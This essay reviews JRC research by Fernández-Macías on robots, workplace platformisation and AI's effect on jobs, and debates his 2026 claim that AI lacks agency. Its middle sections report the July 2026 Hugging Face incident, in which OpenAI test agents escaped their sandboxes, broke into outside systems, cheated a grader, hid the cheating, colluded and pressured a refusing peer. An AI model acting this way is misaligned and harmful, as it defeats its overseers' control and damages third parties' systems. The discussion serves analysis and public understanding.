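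In the best-known study with a contrary result, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and found that robots reduced employment. Fernández-Macías and colleagues reply that many later studies, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Dario Guarascio and co-authors, support their view that the effects are modest. Taken together, the studies count against large job losses from robots in Europe, but the American result could still be right for the United States, where industries and labour market institutions are different.

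The findings on robots are less informative about AI. Robots mostly do repetitive manual work such as welding, handling and moulding. In 2016, three manufacturing sectors had 73% of the EU's robots. German car factories alone, which account for less than 1% of EU employment, had 27%. A technology with such a narrow reach could hardly have transformed the whole labour market. AI software can spread through offices without new machinery, and the occupations most exposed to it are ones that industrial robots barely affected.

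The robot studies give a reason to doubt that automating tasks must reduce employment. Andre Jungmittag and Pesole estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in robot use raised labour productivity in European industry by 3.3%, and more productive firms can cut prices and sell more. Whether AI reduces employment depends on how much demand grows and how many of a worker's tasks AI takes over, and neither can be determined from data on welding robots.

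The JRC also ran case studies with the International Labour Organization in car, clothing and footwear factories in five countries. Managers usually moved workers to other tasks when they introduced new machines, and the researchers saw no immediate net job losses. Fernández-Macías and colleagues add that automation still creates the conditions for losses in the medium and long term, unless production grows. They tend to leave this important qualification out of their more reassuring summaries.

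### How AIM-WORK measured platformisation

Fernández-Macías and his colleagues had much less data on how software manages people in ordinary jobs. An earlier JRC survey covered only Germany and Spain. For the AIM-WORK survey, interviewers phoned a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70,316 people took part.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) measures platformisation in three parts, using people's answers about which digital tools they used at work, whether digital systems monitored them, and whether software managed them, for example by allocating tasks or evaluating performance.

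Over 90% of workers used digital tools. About 30% had used AI for work at least once in the previous 12 months, mostly chatbots for writing and translation. The share ranged from more than a third of white-collar workers to 6% of those in elementary occupations. Employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, and software automatically allocated the working time of 24%.

Some of these practices are more intrusive than others. A system that records when people arrive may do little more than a punch clock. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues therefore grouped workers by the combination of practices they faced.

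| Category | Share of EU workers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 6% | No platformisation of any kind |
| Digital tools only | 33% | No digital monitoring or algorithmic management |
| Partial platformisation | 42% | Some monitoring or algorithmic management, but none of the combinations below |
| Informational platformisation | 9% | Monitoring of activities such as calls and e-mails, plus automatic evaluation |
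| Physical platformisation | 7% | Monitoring of physical location, plus automatic direction of work |
| Full platformisation | 2% | All forms of monitoring and algorithmic management at once |

In *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), an article for the online magazine Social Europe, Fernández-Macías and his co-authors define the partial group as workers who face one form of monitoring and one of algorithmic management. Under that definition, workers whom software monitors but does not manage would fit no group. But the six groups cover 99% of workers, so the partial group almost certainly includes those who are only monitored.

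Informational platformisation is most common in finance and insurance, and physical platformisation in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. Overall, platformisation is more widespread in eastern and southern Europe than in the north and west. AI use is highest in Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, which are generally not the countries with the most platformisation.

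### Platformisation and working conditions

Workers in the full and physical groups reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility than others. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant negative association for the informational group or for most partial forms. The two groups with clear problems make up about 9% of EU workers, mostly in manual jobs, far fewer than the 60% who face some degree of platformisation.

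The survey can't show that software caused these differences, because each person answered it only once. Lorry drivers and warehouse workers often had tight schedules and little autonomy long before anyone tracked them digitally. Employers may also choose to monitor the jobs they already control most closely. In both cases, platformised workers would report worse conditions even if the software had no effect.

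Researchers can adjust for occupation, sector and education, but two warehouses that look identical in a survey may have very different managers. Interviewing the same workers before and after their employer introduced a system would give better evidence, especially if researchers also interviewed similar workers whose employer had not yet introduced it. Workers also can't report monitoring they don't know about. In a policy brief on AIM-WORK, the Joint Research Centre (2025) says there is still little evidence on platformisation.

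Other JRC research makes a causal link plausible. In the factory case studies, some workers lost autonomy and faced more intense work and closer monitoring as factories introduced new technology, although the technology also reduced heavy and repetitive tasks. Case studies can show how such changes happen in particular workplaces, but not how common they are across Europe.

### Does platformisation matter more than robots?

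Fernández-Macías and three colleagues summarised their conclusions in *The Real Digital Revolution At Work* (2025), also written for Social Europe. They argue that, of the three changes, digitisation has had the most effect so far and automation the least, but that platformisation may matter most in the long run, especially if AI strengthens it. They suspect that the current debate about AI and job losses is as misguided as the earlier one about robots.

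The first part of this is convincing for industrial robots in Europe. The comparison with platformisation is harder to judge because the JRC looked for the effects of robots in employment figures and for those of platformisation in workers' reports of stress and autonomy. There is no common scale for weighing extra stress against a lost job. Platformisation reaches far more workers than robots do, but most of them show no clear sign of harm.

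The forecast about AI depends on whether AI affects jobs as earlier digital technology did. Recent European evidence is mixed. In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI had increased, while employers asked for a narrower range of skills within each job. This fits Fernández-Macías's view that technology changes jobs more than it destroys them. However, LISER, the Luxembourg institute behind the study, highlights growth in demand for AI skills between 2018 and 2023. If the other results cover the same years, they capture little of the effect of generative AI.

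British evidence points the other way. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% below the level implied by hiring patterns before ChatGPT. It suggests that displacement may already outweigh the gains from higher productivity. AI may not explain the whole gap, since other things changed in the British economy over the same period, and a drop in postings doesn't necessarily mean a drop in employment.

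Still, an early effect of AI would probably appear in vacancies. A firm that uses AI to do more with the same staff may stop replacing people who leave. Total employment can then stay high for some time, particularly if other sectors are growing, so Europe's high employment figures are weaker evidence against job losses from AI than Fernández-Macías and his colleagues suggest.

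## The 2026 argument that AI has no agency

Fernández-Macías also has a theoretical reason for doubting that AI will replace workers, which he sets out in *Can machines replace human workers?*, a working paper the JRC published in July 2026. He presents no new data and builds the argument step by step from simple definitions.

1. Human labour has an operational and an agentic component. The operational component is carrying out steps that someone can specify in advance. The agentic component is interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating.
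2. Machines can replace the operational component but not the agentic one.
3. Employers can therefore automate work only once they have removed the judgement from it and reduced it to predefined tasks. Whether a machine can take over a job depends on how the employer organises the work, not on the content of the tasks.
4. AI extends the range of operational work that machines can do. It also seems to exercise judgement, but this agency is simulated, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.
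5. AI therefore cannot fully replace human labour and keep its productive value.

A hotel receptionist, for example, does operational work when she finds a booking, takes payment and hands over a key, and a kiosk can do all of that. When a guest arrives in tears without a booking and the hotel is full, she has to work out what is wrong and what the hotel can do. On Fernández-Macías's account, the hotel can replace her with a kiosk only if it first decides that reception no longer includes such cases.

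### Taylorism and machine learning

His historical example is Taylorism, named after Frederick Taylor, an early 20th-century American efficiency expert. Managers divided work into small parts, timed them, set one best method and took control of how workers did the job, according to a column in the trade magazine destinationCRM. A machinist might once have chosen the tools and the order of cuts for a metal part. Under Taylorism, he followed an instruction card, and an engineer could then design a machine to carry out the same steps.

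Fernández-Macías concludes that employers have typically taken agency out of work before mechanising it. He and Bisello had earlier inferred something similar from the rise of routine within jobs.

Machine learning is a problem for this step. Engineers had to specify everything a conventional machine did, so someone had to standardise the work first. Developers trained translation software on huge numbers of existing translations, without a manager first turning the translators' judgement into rules. Fernández-Macías could answer that training on past work itself extracts the judgement in it. But in that case employers don't need to reorganise a job before automating it, and the technology matters as well as the organisation of work.

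### Two possible futures

Fernández-Macías describes a dystopian future in which a few people hold all the agency and operational systems do everything else. His claim that AI cannot fully replace human labour does not rule out this future.

Suppose ten insurance clerks each spend 32 hours a week on standard claims and eight on disputed ones. The disputed claims take 80 hours a week in total, or two full-time jobs. If the insurer gives them all to two clerks and automates the rest, eight people lose their jobs even though no machine has replaced anyone's judgement.

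Employers can also find other work for people. *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (Trattner, 2026) describes how IKEA introduced a customer-service bot in 2021 that now deals with nearly three-quarters of the customers who use it. IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them to handle the hard cases and sell interior design over video. This fits the division into operational and agentic work well, but keeping the workers depended on IKEA having something else for them to sell.

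In the better future, AI extends individual workers' abilities. Fernández-Macías thinks this requires treating AI as a public good instead of a private corporate asset. Economists usually use "public good" for things like street lighting, which is hard to deny to anyone and which one person can use without leaving less for others. He contrasts it with a corporate asset, which suggests his main concern is who controls AI. Companies that control it can decide whether workers direct the software or have to follow its instructions.

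"Requires" seems too strong, though. A public employer could use publicly owned AI to dictate every step of its staff's work. In the JRC's 2025 review, Fernández-Macías and colleagues described regulation and collective bargaining as crucial to how technology affects workers. Both could protect workers' control over their tools even if private companies still owned the AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

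A real case tested the paper's claims about AI within days of its publication. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent, and OpenAI later announced that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

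In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, an article for Social Europe, Fernández-Macías (2026) argues that the agents showed a lack of agency when they coordinated, cheated and hid their cheating, even though no human had told them to. He defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes testing for it by checking whether a system can refuse a task based on its own values or interests.

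By his account, the agents had extraordinary operational ability but hardly any ability to question OpenAI's instructions. Between 30% and 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat, then went to enormous lengths to hide it from a check that did not exist. He argues that real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks and probably refused them, and would have broken out of their containment to be free. He calls these agents' behaviour obedience rather than rebellion because they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly.

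OpenAI gives a lower figure for the hardest tasks, reporting that 198 of the 898 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. It says only that some tasks may have no known solution. The difference barely weakens his argument, because OpenAI also names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a cause of the incident.

Fernández-Macías holds people responsible for what happened. If AI systems cannot originate goals, accountability lies with whoever sets their goals and operating conditions. The facts support him. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. It also had monitoring software that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but was not running it on these tests.

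However, his conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on his view of agency. Employers are often legally responsible for what their employees do at work, even though employees are agents. OpenAI would be responsible for running a dangerous test without proper safeguards whether or not its models were agents.

He also sees a lesson for business, since employers are already reluctant to let systems they don't fully understand organise work. That may be true of advanced AI, but the AIM-WORK results show that simpler software already organises some of the work in many workplaces.

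### Were the agents obeying?

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper or the article, and Fernández-Macías's paper had no recorded citations in early September 2026. Readers can still check some of his argument against other accounts of the incident.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company wanted to test how well its models could exploit flaws in particular pieces of software, but the agents sought a good score by other means. They were no more obeying OpenAI than a student who steals the answers to an exam is obeying the teacher who set it.

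Fernández-Macías also writes that the agents acted for the sole purpose of fulfilling their tasks. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun looking for access and information that might be useful to the group. Agents also adopted goals from one another. Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as writing that agents were often interested in helping their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own task.

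OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which models learned to work together. The episode shows that training can give a system tendencies that nobody assigned or wanted, though it does not prove that the agents had goals of their own in the full sense. Fernández-Macías's claim that AI agents always follow goals defined by human beings does not account for such tendencies.

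*AI Insurgencies?* (Duarte, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more carefully. Duarte, who directs an institute of intercultural studies in Cali, compares the agents with guerrilla groups. He finds that they had leaders, recruits and deserters, but no cause except the one set by their grader, which made the group "insurgent in its means and not in its ends". He also warns that METR had one of the models involved in the incident read the transcripts, and that this model tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was reviewing. The agents' published words are therefore a filtered sample, and every interpretation of their motives should be treated with caution.

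### Can any model pass the refusal test?

Fernández-Macías addresses the objection that people also carry out absurd and harmful orders, yet nobody denies them agency. He replies that agency depends on whether someone can refuse an order, not whether they do. A person who follows an unethical order has to overcome something, such as their judgement, values or discomfort, and that is why others hold them responsible. He says AI systems have nothing to overcome because they have no ends that an order could conflict with.

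The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to use because an observer can see whether someone refuses but not whether they could have. The best evidence that a system can refuse is that it sometimes does, and some of the agents did. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. Fernández-Macías attributes such refusals to statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and took part in others.

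People are inconsistent too. A nurse may refuse an unsafe instruction in the morning and follow a similar one at the end of a long shift, and nobody concludes that she has no values. If obedience shows that a model has no ends and refusal is only chance, then nothing a model does could count as agency, and the conclusion rests entirely on the prior belief that these systems have no ends.

A better version would test whether a model's refusals respond to reasons. Researchers could check whether the model refuses more often as the likely harm increases, and whether it still refuses when they reword the request or when refusing means losing a reward.

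The evidence from the incident is mixed on these points. One agent stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Others declined and also acted to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This favours Fernández-Macías's view of AI as an instrument whose behaviour depends on how people set it up, although people also behave differently in different workplaces.

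Future models may refuse more reliably, since OpenAI is now training them to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. Fernández-Macías could say that the values behind those refusals would be OpenAI's and not the model's own. That reply would make the test depend on where values come from. People get many of their values from parents, schools and colleagues, so he would need to explain why upbringing can produce values of one's own but training cannot.

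### Joshua Gans's more alarmed reading

Joshua Gans, an economist who has written papers and books on AI, had long been optimistic about the technology. He had argued against slowing AI down until there was evidence of harm, and for acting firmly if that evidence came. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says the Hugging Face incident provided that evidence, much sooner than he had imagined.

Joshua Gans is most troubled that some agents gave up their own test results to help the group find out whether its cheating would get past the grader. In a passage that Weiß (2026) reproduces in *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident*, he writes that, as far as anyone knows, the agents' payoffs included no altruism towards the group, and that he doesn't think game theory can explain what they did.

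Fernández-Macías finds the "sacrifice" much less mysterious. AI systems routinely start copies of themselves to work in parallel and then end them, and developers had trained these models to coordinate and help each other. In his view, the word "sacrifice" only reflects the human-like language that developers designed the systems to use.

He has the better explanation here. Game theorists usually assume that players act to increase their payoff in the current game, but a model's behaviour also reflects what earlier training rewarded. A habit of cooperation could carry over into a test where it was not rewarded. Gans also quotes an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which the agents regarded some of the runs as already "poisoned", so they had less to lose in those runs. But the explanation from training also weakens Fernández-Macías's reading of the incident as obedience, since nobody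 had assigned the agents the goal of helping this group.

Fernández-Macías and Gans are closer on the danger. Fernández-Macías says that a lack of agency does not make the incident less concerning. Gans's main practical worry is that people with bad intentions could direct models that are already available to do the same things deliberately, and he concludes that defenders will need AI as well. An AI that simply follows instructions would suit such people. This also complicates treating AI as a public good, if that means letting anyone have the most capable models.

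### Does replacing a worker require real agency?

Fernández-Macías uses "agency" in two senses. When he divides labour into components, the agentic component is interpretation, judgement, adaptation and innovation, while in his discussion of AI, agency is the capacity to originate one's own goals. The argument depends on the two going together, but in most jobs people exercise judgement in pursuit of goals they didn't set. For example, a clerk who settles an ambiguous insurance claim uses judgement to serve a goal the insurer chose.

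The agents in the incident divided up work, changed their plans and discovered previously unknown security flaws. By any ordinary standard they adapted and innovated, even if all their goals came from elsewhere. Mollick's *Agency and Agents* (2026) defines agency as "the initiative to act" and treats the incident as the most important evidence that AI systems now show it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "agency" means. In practice, an employer needs to know whether a system's judgements are good enough and cheap enough, not whether they are real.

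Fernández-Macías's best reply would be that the ability to refuse is part of what makes workers productive. An accountant who won't sign false accounts protects the firm, as does an engineer who reports that a task makes no sense. The OpenAI agents badly lacked this ability. Some had the correct answer for days but kept attacking other companies' systems, which did not improve their score. An employer that replaced its staff with such systems would lose the value of workers who can refuse.

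Still, the employer needs the system to stop at the right moment, and training might achieve that without giving the system any ends of its own. Whether training can do so reliably is an empirical question that a definition of agency can't settle.

For now, many employers keep people to check what AI produces. Trattner gives the example of a Norwegian newspaper whose AI once reported that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. An editor there now reads every summary the AI writes. Trattner also worries that checkers stop paying attention as the tools improve. An editor who approves every summary without thinking formally keeps the agentic part of the job but no longer exercises much judgement.

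### Task content and work organisation

The paper is in some tension with Fernández-Macías's earlier work on AI exposure. The 2021 exposure scores depend on the content of an occupation's tasks, but Fernández-Macías (2026) says that whether work can be automated depends on how employers organise it.

The two approaches are compatible if exposure only shows where AI might be useful. Whether an employer replaces workers or gives them a better tool would depend on how much judgement the job still involves. Fernández-Macías takes roughly this position in his Social Europe article, saying that AI now reaches practically every occupation but replaces only the operational part of the work.

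Shops could automate cashiers' jobs despite their low exposure score partly because scanning and payment were already a fixed sequence of steps. Doctors scored much higher but keep a lot of discretion. Readers can easily miss this difference in how work is organised when newspapers report the rankings. For example, El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (2026), an article on JRC research, put doctors, technicians and managers at the top of its list.

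Others have criticised exposure scores in similar ways. The ETF (2026), an EU agency that works on training in neighbouring countries, notes that studies using these scores often miss how organisations redesign work around new technology, and that theoretical measures often overestimate job losses. Laura Nurski, who worked with Fernández-Macías on the JRC's 2025 review, contrasted a "task model" of AI with an "organisational model" in slides for the ETF (2025).

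The reconciliation is only partial. People use several of the 14 abilities behind the exposure scores, such as comprehension, planning and communication, when they exercise judgement. If AI becomes good at them, it is moving into what Fernández-Macías calls the agentic component, and employers can use the result in the same ways whether or not it is called simulated. The content of tasks also limits what reorganisation can achieve. For example, a manager can script a cleaner's day to the minute and still lack a robot that can clean a cluttered bathroom.

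The task taxonomy he built with Bisello could be used to combine the two approaches, because it covers both content and methods. A score based on content alone would rate a call-centre insurance seller and an independent broker about equally exposed, but if the 2026 argument is right, the call-centre job should be much easier to automate. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among jobs with similar exposure scores, employers cut more staff where workers had less autonomy to begin with. If they cut just as many where workers had a lot of autonomy, that would count against the claim that employers must remove judgement from work before they can automate it.
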